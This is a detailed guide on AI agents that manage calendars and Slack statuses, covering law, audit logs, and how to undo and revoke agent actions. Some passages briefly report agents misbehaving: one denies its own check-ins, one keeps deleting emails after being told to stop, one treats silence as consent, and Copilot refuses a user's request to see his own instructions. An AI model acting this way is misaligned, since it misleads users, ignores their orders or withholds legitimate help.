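Suppose the product manager's largest client invites her to a 14:00 call about renewing its contract. Her agent has created a focus-time event, so Google Calendar automatically declines the call with the message "Declined because I am in focus time". A colleague would know that she blocks out her afternoons and might ask for another time. The client may conclude that she values uninterrupted time more than its business.

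An employee may decide how to spend her afternoon, but her relationship with a client belongs to the company, which could reasonably forbid agents to decline meeting invitations from outsiders without approval. Ordinary code can easily enforce this rule by checking whether the organiser's email address belongs to the company.

AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) supports this by recommending that organisations define in advance which actions need human approval. It lists sending communications among the irreversible actions, alongside making payments and permanently deleting data. Read literally, the recommendation would also cover a refusal sent to the colleague at the next desk. That seems excessive, since the product manager can easily put things right with him in person.

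An honest automatic message would help the client more than a polite excuse. The agent could leave the invitation open and write, "This is an automatic reply. I haven't seen your invitation yet and will answer by five." The client would then know that nobody has declined the call. The product manager has to keep that promise, so the agent should send the message only if she will be free to answer by five.

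### Whether recipients can tell

In the main products, colleagues usually can't tell that an agent made a change unless the text says so. Slack's sample profile for developers has no field for who or what set the status, so a colleague's software can't detect this either. When Copilot moves a meeting or Google Calendar declines one, it can also look as if the user did it.

A label would be easy to add. The words "(set by assistant)" and the space before them take up 19 of the 100 characters Slack allows for a status. A colleague who saw the label would know to check before relying on the status.

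The label would also show the user's colleagues that she uses an agent and that it probably reads her calendar. A manager who dislikes such tools might hold this against her, and a client might feel brushed off. If she writes some statuses herself and the agent writes the rest, the labels would also show roughly when she was at her keyboard.

On the other hand, the people who write to her have an interest in knowing about the agent. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission published on 4 December 2026, points out that people who write to someone whose agent is connected to her private messages probably don't know that it may read what they send. The Commission was mainly concerned with companies that planned to train models on those messages, and several have now promised not to. But a colleague who sends the product manager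 a confidential note is just as unlikely to know that her agent may read it.

Labelling every status that an agent sets is probably not worthwhile. If half the statuses in a company carried a label, people would stop noticing it, and a wrong "Busy until 3" seldom does much damage. Labels are more useful on replies to invitations, because the organiser is about to act on the reply. "Automatic reply, I haven't seen this invitation" gives the organiser the one fact that affects their plans and reveals little else about the invitee. The organiser doesn't need to know which product the invitee uses.

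### What an employer can set and see

An employer can change a person's Slack status as well as read it. On paid plans, an administrator's software can change another member's profile, including the status, by including that member's ID in the request. The workspace must allow profile changes through the API, and the administrator must rank above the member. Only an owner can change an administrator's status, and only the primary owner can change another owner's. One token can update 30 people a minute, so a company of 600 could change everyone's status in 20 minutes.

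This power has good uses, such as copying approved leave from the holiday system. But an employer could also put "Available for calls" beside the name of someone at lunch, and her colleagues would have no reason to doubt that she wrote it.

An agent can accidentally gain the power to change other people's Slack statuses. Slack gives a token the role of the person who installed the app. If an IT administrator connects an assistant to keep her own status up to date, the token may also let the assistant change the statuses of people whose Slack role ranks below hers. Connecting the assistant through an account without administrator rights would be safer.

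Managers can also treat presence as a measure of work. ITPro's *Wells Fargo firing staff for using 'mouse jiggler' tools raises questions* reports that the American bank dismissed more than a dozen employees in May 2024 over simulated keyboard activity. They allegedly used "mouse jigglers", cheap devices or programs that move the cursor to make a computer seem in use. According to TechRadar's *Banking giant Wells Fargo fires employees over fake mouse and keyboard jiggling*, disclosures to a financial regulator revealed the dismissals, and it is unclear how the bank detected the devices.

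Judging people by their activity can produce the behaviour it was meant to prevent. The Star's *Mouse shakers, power naps* (2024) cites a survey in which monitored employees were much more likely to take unapproved breaks. A survey can't show whether the monitoring or the breaks came first, because employers may choose to monitor staff they already distrust.

Newer features collect more of this information, although their makers present them as helping employees. Microsoft's *Maintain accurate presence in Teams on the Web* (2025) announced an optional setting that detects activity elsewhere on the device, so that someone working in a spreadsheet doesn't appear away in Teams. In March, Fortune (2026) reported on a Teams feature that shares employees' locations. Microsoft said the feature was opt-in and "not a monitoring tool". Jessica Vitak, a professor at the University of Maryland, called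 it "a solution in search of a problem". Employees may feel pressured to opt in if a manager can see who has opted out.

Agents make presence even less reliable as evidence of work. An agent that operates the product manager's own computer may click and type while she is at lunch, which keeps her marked as active. Her keystroke record might then look the same as those of the Wells Fargo employees who allegedly set out to look busy, even though she had no such intention. If her agent instead marks her as away so that she can concentrate, she will look absent during the two most productive hours of her day.

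An employer that allows agents should not discipline anyone based only on Slack's green dot. An employee whose agent works through her computer would be wise to tell her manager about the agent before anyone examines her activity records.

### Accuracy and automated decisions under the GDPR

A status is personal data because it is information about an identifiable person. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The organisation responsible must take every reasonable step to erase or correct, without delay, data that are inaccurate given the purpose for which it uses them. British law has the same principle, and *Data protection and privacy risks*, a report by the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, quotes the statutory definition of "inaccurate", which is "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". "In a meeting until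 3" would be inaccurate if there were no meeting. "Busy until 3" is harder to classify, though it could still mislead.

How careful an employer has to be depends on what they use the status for. A status that is wrong one day in ten may be good enough for arranging lunch with someone, but not for a disciplinary hearing. Most employers could reasonably give every automatic status an expiry time, which takes little effort.

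The accuracy rule mainly protects the person the data describes. The product manager can ask her employer to correct a false status beside her name. The organiser who planned his meeting around a false refusal has no similar claim, because the refusal was information about her.

The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for how their agents use personal information, so an employer can't avoid these duties by blaming the software. Responsibility is harder to assign when an employee connects a private agent to her work account without telling anyone. Hennis reports that the AEPD advises employees to use only assistants their organisation has authorised, and says employees may be responsible for actions they have authorised themselves.

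Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The AEPD's guidance for organisations repeats the tests that European regulators use for a similarly significant effect. The decision must be capable of significantly affecting someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, of having a prolonged or permanent impact on them or, in extreme cases, of excluding or discriminating against them.

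A declined budget meeting will almost never meet that standard. It might if the agent worked for a recruiter and turned down the only interview time a candidate could offer. An employer's system that automatically cut someone's pay after too many hours "away" would be a much clearer case. The employer couldn't avoid Article 22 by having a manager click "Confirm" on every pay cut, because the AEPD expects a human reviewer to have the authority to change the outcome and the information and time to judge it.

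Many harmful acts fall outside Article 22. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that breaches someone's confidentiality by emailing information. The organisation still has to manage that risk, and the AEPD suggests designing certain actions to be reversible.

### When an agent accepts a commitment

Accepting a meeting rarely creates a contract. If the product manager's agent accepts a half-hour catch-up and she doesn't turn up, she has been rude, but nobody can sue her. Accepting might create a contract, though, if a client sends an invitation titled "Confirm delivery by 20 December", with the terms in the description, and the agent accepts because her calendar is free.

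English and American agency law, which governs how one person can bind another, distinguishes actual from apparent authority. An agent has actual authority to do what the person it represents, the principal, has expressly or implicitly allowed. It has apparent authority when the principal's own words or conduct lead someone else to reasonably believe that the agent may act, even if the principal has privately forbidden it.

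Software isn't a legal person, so it can't be an agent in this strict sense. Courts are more likely to treat its acceptance as the act of the person or company using it. Under statutes in most US states, a contract can be formed through software even if no human reviewed what the software did. But the two kinds of authority still help to separate the questions a court would have to answer.

The product manager allowed her agent to accept meetings, not to promise deliveries, so the agent had no actual authority to agree to the date. The client saw only an acceptance from her account and could reasonably believe that she would attend. It is more doubtful that the client could reasonably believe her company had promised to deliver, because people don't usually agree to delivery terms by clicking "Yes" on a calendar entry. The client's case would be stronger if she had confirmed earlier dates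 that way.

Her position in the company also matters. If her employer lets her negotiate deliveries, the client has good reason to take her acceptance seriously. If she has no such role, and her employer did nothing to suggest she did, connecting an agent can't give her one.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a customer who bought tickets after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's own website, not an employee's assistant. Still, a company whose agent misleads a client would be unwise to rely on the same defence.

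It may be hard to work out who is responsible when several companies supply parts of the agent. An exploratory note published in July 2026 by France's data protection authority, the CNIL, and the country's AI and Digital Council finds that liability is hard to establish with so many parties involved, according to a summary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The note also warns of harm when an agent misreads what the user meant and carries out the whole request. It is not binding, but it recommends human oversight of critical actions, which for a calendar agent would surely include accepting an invitation that contains delivery terms.

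### When the EU AI Act applies

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must design those systems so that people can supervise them, and organisations that use them must assign competent staff to do so. Managing someone's calendar isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so these duties don't apply to an assistant that declines meetings.

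The list's employment category covers AI intended for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance. An employer would come within the Act if it used a model to rank staff by hours of presence and the number of invitations they declined. An employer that used an ordinary calendar assistant this way could also take on the duties of a provider, because it would have changed the system's purpose.

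A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural task or something similarly minor, unless it profiles people. A tool that only converts leave requests into calendar entries might qualify, but one that ranks employees would not.

A separate provision, Article 50, requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. If the product manager's agent exchanges several messages with a client to find a new time, this duty probably applies. It is less clear whether a single declined invitation counts as an interaction.

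The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for employment systems to 2 December 2027 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus. Until then, an employee whose employer ranks her by her Slack activity indicator must rely mainly on the GDPR and national employment law.

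## Reviewing, undoing and revoking what the agent does

If a product manager comes back from lunch to find that she has declined a budget meeting and doesn't remember doing it, she needs a record that software created when the reply was sent. Her agent's explanation isn't enough, because a model would generate it afterward and it can be wrong. Grok Bot, for example, denied its background check-ins when users asked about them.

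### What a record of a declined meeting should contain

An audit log lists actions, with the time of each, the software that carried it out and the authority it used. For a user who wants to understand or reverse a change, an entry should answer six questions: what changed, from what to what, when, by which software, under which instruction, and who heard about it. An entry for the budget meeting might look like this:

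```
What:         Reply to "Budget meeting", Thursday 10 December, 14:00-15:00
Before:       No reply
After:        Declined
When:         Tuesday 8 December 2026, 12:52 GMT
Software:     Calendar assistant, client ID 4471-b, using the user's own token
Instruction:  "Decline meetings that clash with contract reviews" (saved 3 November)
Reason:       Overlaps "Contract review", Thursday, 13:00-15:00
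Approval:     Not requested
Told:         Organiser, by email at 12:52; user, by notice at 12:53
Message:      "Sorry, I can't make this one."
```

The "Before" line shows her how serious the change was and what to restore. Google's *Calendar API . events* lists four values for a guest's reply: needsAction, declined, tentative and accepted. Declining a meeting she had accepted is more serious than declining one she hadn't answered (needsAction), because it breaks a promise and the organiser may already have put her on the agenda.

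The entry names the software separately from the token because the calendar service would otherwise show only that the product manager declined. It quotes that day's wording of the instruction, since she may edit it later. The application should save the instruction when it applies it, because a model prompted for a reason a week later may produce a plausible one that had nothing to do with the refusal.

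Recording "Approval: Not requested" is more useful than leaving the field empty, because an empty field could also mean that the user was asked and didn't answer, or that nobody recorded the answer.

A good record also contains sensitive information. If the clash had been with an appointment at her fertility clinic, the "Reason" line would show that. She should be able to read the whole entry, but her employer's administrators rarely need to see more than the action, the time and the software that made the change.

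### Slack keeps no audit record of a status change

An agent can change a user's Slack status without the change appearing in Slack's audit log. According to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*, the log records a profile update only when someone changes a name, pronouns, job title or profile image. The list omits the status fields, even though software changes them through the same method as the listed fields, users.profile.set.

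Slack logs the change if an agent adds "(busy until 3)" to the product manager's display name, but not if the agent sets her status to "At the fertility clinic until 3".

The log records when someone installs an app and when an app gains new scopes. An investigator could use it to establish that an agent had been able to set a user's status since September, for example, but not that the agent set a particular status.

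Slack records more about its own agent, Slackbot. When Slackbot edits a shared document for a user, the log entry includes the line "acting_agent: Slackbot" and identifies the message that led to the edit, which is nearly enough to show what instruction Slackbot was given. Slack also logs calendar events that an AI app creates for a user. It has a separate entry for Slackbot document edits that skipped the normal approval preview, but none for status changes that skipped approval.

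The reference lists 11 events for agents that use Slack's MCP server, covering searching, reading channels, threads and profiles, sending messages, and working with canvases (Slack's shared documents). None concerns setting a status, because the server has no tool for it. Agents can now also schedule messages, add reactions, create channels and upload files through the server, but the reference lists no separate MCP event for any of these actions. The log does record channel creation and file uploads as ordinary events, but those entries may not show that an agent was involved.

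Slack offers audit logs only on Enterprise subscriptions, so nobody at a small company on a cheaper plan can read them. On Enterprise, only the organisation's owners and members with a special audit role have access, so the product manager can't look up her own entries. Those with access can find the logs under the organisation's security settings and filter them by user, date or event. Software that reads the logs needs a token from an organisation owner.

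She could keep her own record of her statuses. Slack notifies subscribed apps whenever a status changes, and Slack's *A user's status has changed* shows that the notification includes the user's profile and a timestamp. A small app could save each notification, so that the previous entry always contained the old status. The record would show what her status changed from and to, and when, but not which software changed it. The app should save only her own statuses, because saving everyone's would create a history of when her colleagues were at lunch or at the doctor's.

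### Google's log names the application

Google keeps a much better record of calendar changes. According to Google's *Calendar log events*, administrators can search fields including the guest's reply to an invitation, the user whose account made the change, and the name and client ID of the application that acted. Entries usually appear within half an hour.

Two newer fields concern agents. "By an agent" shows, as true or false, whether an agent performed the action, and "User approved" shows whether the user approved an action performed with an agent. An administrator who looked up the declined budget meeting might learn within a minute that an assistant had declined it.

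The "User approved" field is either true or blank, so a blank could mean that the user was never asked or that her answer wasn't recorded. In the field for the agent's product, Google so far supports only flows built in Workspace Studio, though it plans to add other agents. Until it does, "By an agent: False" may not rule out an agent, so an administrator should also check the application's name. An agent that clicks "No" in the user's browser may leave an entry that looks like the user's own click.

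Focus-time events complicate the search because the agent creates the event but Google Calendar sends the refusals. Google doesn't explain which application the log lists for those refusals, so the administrator may have to find the log entry for the event's creation and see which application created it.

Google's log includes the email notifications connected with a change, so it can help show who was told about it. It has no field for the user's standing instruction, which appears only in the agent's own records, if the developer keeps any.

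The product manager can't read the log herself. An administrator needs a particular privilege to open it, and by default the search covers only the last seven days. When customers ask Reclaim why an event moved, its guide *Viewing calendar event logs in Google Workspace* refers them to their company's log and suggests that they ask their IT team for access. They also need the event's ID, which is in the address of its editing page. The log shows event titles to administrators, so they may still see a clinic appointment that never appeared in the product manager's Slack status.

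### Copilot's activity history is for the user

Microsoft's Copilot does the most to help users review changes to their calendars, because they can read its activity history themselves, including the explanation for each action. Users also get notifications in the Copilot button on the Outlook calendar, according to itelio's *Proactively RSVP to meetings and remove canceled meetings in Outlook*, a copy of Microsoft's January notice to administrators. For meetings that Copilot moves, Microsoft points users to Outlook's notifications pane and says that email notifications are coming.

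A user who spends the day in Teams or on her phone may therefore not see a notice until she next opens Outlook.

Some replies also show the recipient that Copilot sent them. In *Your Calendar Just Got a Brain*, Petersen describes finding an email in April, sent in his name, that he hadn't written. It read "Accepted by Copilot on behalf of Petersen, Pat." The label lets an organiser distinguish an automatic acceptance from one the invitee made personally, which is usually impossible in Slack or Google Calendar.

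The history doesn't replace a company's audit log. Microsoft said in its spring notice that the calendar features didn't change audit logging. An explanation in the user's history may help her understand a refusal, but an administrator may not be able to find that explanation six months later.

Here is how the three records compare:

| | Slack status | Google Calendar log | Copilot activity history |
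|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Not logged | Yes | Yes |
| From what to what | Not logged | The new reply; the old one may need an earlier entry | The action taken |
| When | Not logged | Yes | Not specified in Microsoft's notices |
| Which software | Not logged | Application name and client ID | Copilot |
| Which instruction | Not logged | No | An explanation for each action |
| Who heard about it | Not logged | Email notifications | Not specified, though a reply may name Copilot |
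| Who can look | Nobody | Administrators | The user |

### Antti Koskela looks for the off switch

A history tells the user what an instruction has done. To stop it, she has to find the instruction itself. Antti Koskela, who turned on automatic acceptance from a pop-up, described on 5 November 2026 how hard this was. He first asked Copilot, which made suggestions along these lines:

1. Look at the rules in Outlook's settings. These turned out to be Outlook's older rules for sorting email, a different feature.
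2. Look at the Copilot page in the settings. He found it "basically empty".
3. Ask Copilot which instructions he had given it. Copilot refused, apparently because it took the question as an attempt to extract its hidden system instructions.

Koskela found no page for managing the automation. Copilot seemed to have no information about its own ability to answer invitations automatically. He concluded that users could nonetheless change the rules only through Copilot, and that they had to use the term it recognised, "email triage", and avoid the words "rules" and "instructions".

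According to Microsoft's help page, users can view recent actions in Copilot and update or delete an instruction there at any time. Outlook's settings have a "Calendar instructions" entry under Copilot, but its "Create instructions" button opens Copilot.

Other descriptions help to reconcile the two. Topedia reports that the settings contain four ready-made prompts, which Outlook passes to Copilot to fetch the information. A user who expected a list of her rules with a switch beside each could reasonably call such a page empty. But the University of Iowa (2026) told its staff in June that the settings panel also showed a log of what Copilot had done. Koskela may have opened a different page or had a different version of Outlook. The university warned that screens could vary by version and rollout stage.

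Koskela's advice about wording is harder to reconcile with Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft's list of "email triage" actions includes flagging, archiving and deleting messages, but not replying to invitations. "Rules" is ambiguous, though, because Copilot can list, disable and delete Outlook's inbox rules, as Microsoft explains elsewhere. The phrase that worked for Koskela may stop working when the model changes.

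The two accounts show that a user manages these instructions by talking to Copilot, and that this can fail even for someone who writes about Microsoft's products professionally. Neither mentions an ordinary off switch. In its spring notice, Microsoft answered "Yes" to the question of whether users can enable or disable the feature themselves, but described only how to enable it.

This is a poor design for something that answers a person's manager in her name, because to delete a rule she has to rely on a model to understand her request, find the right rule and remove it. Microsoft already has a better design for scheduled prompts, which run a request to Copilot at set times. They now have their own list in the Copilot app, under Tasks and then Scheduled. The worldwide rollout of this new version began on 30 November (Microsoft, 2026). A similar list for Calendar Instructions, with a delete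 button on each line, would have spared Koskela his search. It would also come closer to the European standard for consent, under which withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

### Restoring a status and reversing a refusal

Suppose the product manager had set her Slack status to "Working from Leeds" until 17:30, and the agent replaced it with "Reviewing contracts until 3". When the agent's status expires at 15:00, hers doesn't come back, because the agent overwrote it and the expiry only clears the current status.

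An agent can avoid this if it follows a short routine:

1. Before changing the status, save the old text, emoji and expiry time.
2. Before restoring it, check that the current status is still the one the agent wrote. If the user has typed a new one since, leave it alone.
3. If the old status would have expired by now, clear the status. Otherwise, write back the saved values.

The second step is easy to forget. Without it, a user who replaces the agent's status with "Home sick" and then clicks "Undo" on an old notice could overwrite her new status with an outdated one that lists her as working from Leeds.

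A deleted calendar entry may be recoverable too. In Google Calendar, users can restore deleted events from the Trash, according to Reclaim's guide. If Copilot has moved a one-on-one meeting, the user can move it back, but the other person then receives a second update.

A refusal is different because the organiser has already received it. The product manager can change her reply from declined to accepted in a few seconds, and her calendar will look as if nothing happened. But the organiser may have dropped her item from the agenda, given her place to somebody else or moved the decision to another week. He will have less to rearrange if she finds out early. Her new reply doesn't reverse those changes, and he may not notice it among his other notifications, so she should write to him: "My assistant declined this by mistake. I can come on Thursday if you still want me there."

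She usually has more time to correct a wrong acceptance than a wrong refusal. If Copilot has accepted a meeting next month that clashes with a school play, she can withdraw tomorrow and David will barely notice. But if she finds out on the morning of the meeting, she has the same problem as with a wrong refusal.

### A notice, a delay or an undo period

Software can let a user catch mistakes in three ways. It can make the change and notify her. It can tell her about the change and wait before making it. Or it can make the change immediately but keep the old value for a set time, so that she can restore it with one click.

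| | When others see the change | What a late correction costs | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | At once | She repairs it by hand | Plain statuses |
| Delay | When the delay ends | Nothing, if she stops it in time | Replies to invitations, under an instruction she has already given |
| Undo period | At once | One click, but others may have acted | Busy blocks and statuses |

The "Undo" button in an email program can be a misleading model for an agent that declines meetings. Gmail holds a message for up to 30 seconds before sending it, and "Undo" cancels the sending. An agent can't take back a refusal that the organiser has already received, so the button should make this clear, perhaps with a label such as "Accept instead and tell the organiser".

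Thirty seconds is long enough for someone who has just clicked "Send" and spotted a typing error, but far too short for a user who is away from her desk. If the product manager checks her notices every two hours, reads each one carefully, and receives invitations at random times, a 30-second delay would let her stop about one mistaken reply in 240. A one-hour delay would let her stop half of them, and a two-hour delay nearly all.

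A longer delay keeps the organiser waiting. If the meeting starts in 90 minutes, he can't wait two hours to hear whether she is coming. A well-designed agent would shorten the delay for urgent meetings or ask her directly. It would also count only her working hours towards the delay. Otherwise an invitation that arrives at 18:00 on Friday would produce a refusal at 19:00, before she had a realistic chance to stop it.

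Replacing an approval step with a delay also repeats the mistake that cancelled Pynadath's research meeting. In both cases, the agent announces its plan, waits and treats silence as permission. The product manager may accept this for refusals under a rule she has already approved, because she agreed to them in advance and the delay only adds a safeguard. If the agent decides to refuse without such a rule, an hour without a reply doesn't mean she has agreed.

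Petersen suggests an instruction that gives the user some of the benefit without any new feature: "Tentatively accept all external meetings and flag them for my review." The client gets an answer, and the user isn't committed either way. Microsoft's list of what Calendar Instructions can do doesn't include tentative replies, so anyone who tries this should check what Copilot sends.

### Three levels of revocation

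Undoing reverses a change the agent has already made. To prevent further changes, the product manager can revoke an instruction, the agent's access to one account, or the whole integration.

**Deleting the instruction.** This is enough if she still trusts the agent and only dislikes one rule.

- In Microsoft 365, she asks Copilot to show her calendar instructions and delete the one she no longer wants. If Copilot misunderstands, she can try Koskela's phrase. She should also check Outlook's separate setting for declining conflicting invitations, which will go on declining them after the Copilot instruction is gone.
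- In Slack, she stops the recurring task in Slackbot. If a fixed calendar sync is setting her status, she turns that off in the calendar app's own settings.
- With Google Calendar, the instruction usually belongs to the outside agent, so she deletes it there. She then looks for focus-time and out-of-office events that the agent has already created.

The agent keeps its permission to act, so it can still apply the user's other rules or decide on its own that she would like a quiet afternoon.

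**Removing a scope or token.** This takes away the agent's ability to act in one account, whatever instructions it still has.

- In Slack, she opens the workspace's app management page, selects the agent's app and revokes her authorisation. If she only wanted to withdraw one scope, she then authorises the app again without it, if the developer allows that.
- In her Google Account, she opens the list of third-party apps and services, selects the agent and deletes the connection. If she wants to keep a morning summary of her calendar, she can reconnect it with read-only access, provided that the developer offers that.
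- With a Microsoft work account, she finds the app in the My Apps portal, chooses to manage it and revokes its permissions. She can withdraw only those she granted herself and has to ask an administrator about the rest. An access token that Microsoft has already issued may keep working for an hour or so.

It is better to revoke the agent's access in Slack, Google or Microsoft than in the agent's own settings, because the agent's developer may have kept a copy of the token. Revoking the token at the service makes any copy useless, though with Microsoft perhaps only once the current access token expires. Telling the agent to stop is even less reliable. Summer Yue's agent went on deleting emails after she told it to stop.

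To disconnect the integration, the user removes the agent from every account, closes her account with its developer and deletes any copy on her computer. If the agent signed in with her password, she also has to change the password and end the agent's open sessions. If several of her agents share connections, as Shane Mac's did, she should check that no other agent still uses them.

A company administrator can stop the app for every employee by uninstalling it from the Slack workspace or blocking it in Google Workspace or Microsoft's admin centre. The app's access may not end automatically when an employee leaves. Slack's audit reference includes an event for an app's token that Slack preserved instead of revoking, usually because the app's owner or installer had left the organisation.

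Slackbot and Copilot are part of the services they act in, so a user can't disconnect them in the same way. She can delete their tasks and instructions and withdraw their access to other accounts, but turning them off completely may require an administrator.

### What remains after revocation

Revoking the agent's token stops new requests, though not always immediately. It doesn't undo earlier ones, because their results are stored in the product manager's profile, her calendar and other people's inboxes.

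| What may remain | Why | What she can do |
|---|---|---|
| A status with no expiry | Slack keeps it until someone clears it | Clear it in Slack |
| An "away" setting | It overrides the automatic signal | Set herself as active again |
| Future focus-time or out-of-office events | Google Calendar does the declining, so it doesn't need the agent | Delete them, or turn off automatic declining |
| Meetings the agent accepted | Organisers still expect her | Review them and withdraw where necessary |
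| Refusals the agent sent | Organisers have already seen them | Write to the organisers she wants to meet |
| Copied calendar data | The developer stored it on its own servers | Ask the developer to delete it |

Developers can easily set a permanent status by mistake. A sample request in Slack's guide sets one that reads "riding a train". If a developer copied the example, that status could stay on a user's profile long after the user had removed the app.

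Focus-time events do more harm, because Google Calendar keeps declining invitations that conflict with them. If the agent created a block for every Thursday afternoon until June, Calendar may still be declining clients' invitations in May. The user could uninstall the agent and change her password and still not find the cause, because the agent is no longer involved.

### A procedure for users

A user who finds a change she didn't want can work through these steps:

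1. **Stop the agent if it is still acting.** Revoke its access in Slack, Google or Microsoft instead of asking it to stop. For Copilot or Slackbot, delete the instruction or task.
2. **Save the history.** Take screenshots of the agent's activity list before closing any account, because the list may disappear with it.
3. **Repair refusals first.** Start with the meetings that begin soonest and those with clients. Change the reply and write to the organiser.
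4. **Check what the agent accepted.** Look at least three months ahead and withdraw from anything that clashes with a private commitment.
5. **Clear what colleagues can see.** Remove the status and check presence, Do Not Disturb and any automatic out-of-office reply.
6. **Search the calendar for events that decline invitations.** Include recurring ones, and look at the calendar's own setting for conflicts.
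7. **Decide how much to revoke.** Delete one bad instruction if the agent is otherwise useful. Remove its access if it did something no instruction covered.
8. **Test the result.** Ask a colleague to send an invitation that the old rule would have answered. If a reply goes out, some instruction, setting or second agent is still active.
9. **Ask for what is missing.** An administrator may be able to find the application's name in Google's log, and the developer can say what data it still holds.
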